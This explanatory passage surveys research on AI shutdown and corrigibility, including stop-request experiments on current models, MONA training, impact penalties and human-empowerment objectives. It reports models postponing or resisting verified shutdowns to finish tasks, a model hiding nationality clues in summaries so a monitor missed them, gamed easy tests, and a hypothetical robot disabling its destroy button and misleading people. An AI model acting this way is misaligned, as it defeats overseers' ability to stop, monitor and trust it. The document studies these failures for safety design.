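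Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent would rather collect three coins than two in an hour, but has no preference between collecting two coins in one hour and ten coins in three hours. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to run for longer. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can step on a button to prolong its run. The reward encouraged agents to make each available run length equally likely and to collect as many coins as possible in the time they had. The agents came close to the best possible result on both measures.

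Thorstad objects that a neutral agent can miss out on much of what it could have collected. In a simplified version of his example, an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press the button and collect two in a long run. An ordinary agent always presses and gets two, while a neutral agent presses half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press only half the time and average 50.5. With two possible run lengths, it can never lose more than half of what was available, but with ten it could lose up to nine-tenths. He calls this loss a "safety tax", and thinks developers should find out how strongly systems resist shutdown before accepting it.

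He also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows shutdown to be a hard problem in the cases that matter most. His dog prefers eating something disgusting on the pavement to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent might prefer to keep running but also prefer to stop once someone asks, either because it respects the request or because the request is evidence that something has gone wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the theorem alone that an agent will resist shutdown, but it depends on the agent giving people's requests real weight, which contradicts step 3 of the optimisation argument.

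### Stop requests to current language models

Thorstad's dog example suggests an obvious test, which is to tell a working agent to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, did this with seven recent models. They inserted a stop request into recordings of agents partway through programming and computer tasks, then noted what each model did next. Because an outsider could fake a stop request, the models could check a digital signature to confirm that it came from the authorised operator.

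Over 63,000 trials, models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also ran smaller tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake stop request in a file the agent was reading. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

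| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

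Without signed instructions, an agent is easy to sabotage if it obeys everyone and hard to stop if it obeys nobody. Much of what looks like resistance therefore comes from doubt about who is asking, and signing instructions, which is fairly simple to engineer, removes most of that doubt.

In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". When told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it hurried to apply its fix first. The same narrow incentive to finish a task appeared in the Gemini experiments. The tests measured only whether models stopped, so they can't show whether any model would disable a switch to keep going. None of these models was built as a quantiliser or a neutral agent, so the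 tests measured the effect of ordinary training.

### Side constraints and penalties on impact

Designers could forbid a system to interfere with its off switch, rather than change how it values being shut down. Such a rule is called a side constraint, and a plan must obey it however well the plan scores. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a system five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. The design enforces this order by giving higher-priority objectives much larger weights.

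If the task can earn at most 1 point and disabling the switch loses 10, no success at the task can make up for disabling it. But a plan with a 1 per cent chance of disabling the switch loses only 0.1 points on average, so a system that maximised its average total would accept that risk for an extra 0.2 points on its task. Nayebi proves that the probability of breaking a safety rule stays within a bound even if the system has learned each objective slightly wrongly. He also proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules after an attacker has modified it, though checking over a limited period is feasible.

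Designers have to specify what a constraint forbids, and they may not think of everything. Impact penalties are more general because they lower a system's score for any large change to the world. One version, attainable utility preservation, penalises a system for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it discourages the system from accumulating power.

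Which plan the system chooses depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a modest plan scores 10 and changes those abilities by 2 units, while a drastic one scores 12 and changes them by 30. With a penalty of 0.1 points per unit, the system chooses the modest plan, by 9.8 to 9, but if the penalty is halved to 0.05, it chooses the drastic one, by 10.5 to 9.9. If the penalty is very high, the system does nothing.

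Impact measures can also miss a person's loss of control, which is the loss that matters most here. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, note that a desirable state may still be reachable even though a person's own actions now have little effect on whether it is reached. If heating software disconnects a tenant's dial but usually keeps the bedroom warm, a measure that only checks whether the bedroom can be warm detects no change, even though the tenant has lost control of the heating.

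### Short-horizon training with human approval

Many of the worst plans take several steps, such as weakening a safeguard now to benefit later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a way to stop training from rewarding such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it looks for the future. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer.

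For instance, an agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. Thorough tests might earn 1.0 and lead to code that earns 0.6. Correct but very easy tests might earn 0.9 and lead to code that earns 1.0. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the easy tests by 1.9 to 1.6. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests, 1.0 and 0.9, so it favours the thorough ones.

Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on a similar task. The ordinary agent earned a higher training reward, but the MONA agent's code did better on tests that neither agent had seen. In a second task, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on them from its summaries. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to hide clues about nationality in its wording that the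 monitor did not catch.

This applies directly to systems that gain by changing people. The feed spent three dull days making its user easier to please in order to earn rewards over the next seven. Under MONA, training would not credit the dull days with those later rewards, so the feed would learn this strategy only if an overseer approved of it. The overseer could also mark down clickbait, which short-sighted training otherwise favours.

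MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as hard-coding test answers or flattering a user. An agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. The overseer has to judge the plan rather than its results. When the researchers instead based approval on how a frozen copy of the model would continue from each summary, the hidden clues about nationality came back.

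### Human power as the objective

All these designs restrain a system whose objective is something other than people's control over their lives. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham want to make that control the objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that tries to increase the number of different things people could achieve if they wanted to, without trying to guess what they want.

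They measure a person's power in bits:

power = log<sub>2</sub> of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of achieving the goal)<sup>2</sup>

On this measure, someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits. The measure squares the chance of achieving each goal, which rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is therefore worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth none. The robot favours actions that score higher but does not always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has missed something important.

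In a small simulated world, a locked door stood between a person and their goal. A robot that did not know the goal learned, in all five training runs, to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied an objective related to the robot's to language models that help with programming. Simulated programmers working with the resulting assistant succeeded almost three times as often on hard problems as those working with one trained to imitate examples. This is a promising result for usefulness, but the test did not involve any threat to people's freedom.

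Choosing whose power to increase is harder. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to empower one user in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, for example because the assistant moved boxes out of the user's way and into the bystander's. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by giving most weight to the people with the least power. A person with *w* bits of power adds −2<sup>−*w*</sup> to the total, so taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers the total by half a point. Giving more power to one other person who has 1 bit raises it by less than that, however much power they gain.

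But gains to several people can outweigh one person's loss. Giving three others four options instead of two adds a quarter of a point each, or 0.75 in all, so the robot would take away the first person's last choice to do it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) includes a setting, ξ, that strengthens the protection by replacing 2<sup>−*w*</sup> with 2<sup>−ξ*w*</sup>. Under this formula, protecting one person's last choice against any gain to eight billion others would require a ξ of about 33, whereas the earlier paper used 1. A robot with such a high setting would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

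Even more awkwardly, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might even disable the pause button if it calculated that people relied heavily enough on its help. They add that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. Such a robot would be a kindly master in Pettit's sense, one that gives people many options but does not let them get rid of it. Heitzig and Potham list these problems themselves and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

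### Whether competition would reward harder optimisation

A developer who limits a system may lose customers to one who doesn't, so even a sound design may not be adopted. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that making an agent optimise less hard across the board would significantly reduce its performance, and does not expect the benefit to justify the loss. It is more favourable to short-horizon training. But Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA, a form of short-horizon training, for today's systems, because the harm those systems can do is still limited.

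The MONA paper also acknowledges that the method would probably never find a strategy like "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who approved only of moves that looked sensible would have discouraged it.

Go, however, has a perfect objective, since winning is all that matters. Most products don't, so a system that optimises harder can be worse. In the test-writing experiment, the ordinary agent had the higher training score but did worse on quality. This supports Grace's view that buyers may prefer weaker optimisers. Buyers also want agents that stop when told to, so ordinary competition should favour at least that part of corrigibility.

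The reply from competition is strongest in the case Grace conceded, where the harm falls on someone else. Suppose an unrestrained system earns its owner £100 and does £20 of damage to other people, while a restrained one earns £95 and does none. Owners will choose the first, although the second is better overall by £15. Charging owners for the damage would reverse their choice, as would any fine above £5. These are familiar remedies, but they require a regulator who can detect the damage or inspect the design, which can be harder than spotting smoke from a factory. A company that lowered *q* from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the limit on expected harm tenfold, but from outside the system might only look a little better at its job.
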